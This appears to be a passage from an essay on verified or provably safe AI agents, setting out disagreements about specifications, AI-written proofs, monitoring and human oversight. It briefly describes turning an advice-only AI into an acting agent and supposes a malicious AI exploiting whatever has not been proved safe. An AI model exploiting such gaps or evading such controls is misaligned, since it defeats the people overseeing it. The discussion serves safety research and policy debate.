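Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann disagree about how much useful work an agent can do under rules that people can verify. Hatfield-Dodds expects companies to keep using systems that nobody can fully specify, because ordinary software will not match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Limiting AI to a tool that only gives advice would not help for long, because someone could easily write a program that queries the tool for the next step and carries it out. Ammann sees large opportunities in areas such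 as balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials, where the benefits could reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Both could be right, in which case verified agents would be common in running power grids but rare in customer service.

People also disagree about how much AI can help with the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon write proofs about software, and this has largely come true. AI wrote the PocketFlow proofs, for example. Although a small program can check such a proof no matter who wrote it, no program can check whether a specification includes everything people care about. ARIA's plan assumes that people can benefit from AI's help without trusting it blindly, but Ammann acknowledges that the size of the benefit still depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is.

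Tegmark and Omohundro also disagree with Krentsel and colleagues about how to handle the gaps that remain. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs in place before anyone deploys a powerful system, because they expect a malicious AI to exploit whatever nobody has proved safe. Krentsel and colleagues think people can narrow the gaps but never be sure of closing them. They recommend monitoring systems in use, revising the requirements and models whenever something goes wrong, and keeping people in charge of important decisions. That approach is sensible for refunds, because a company can recover from the first bad one, but it would be reckless for a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, where it may be safer to give the agent no access at all.
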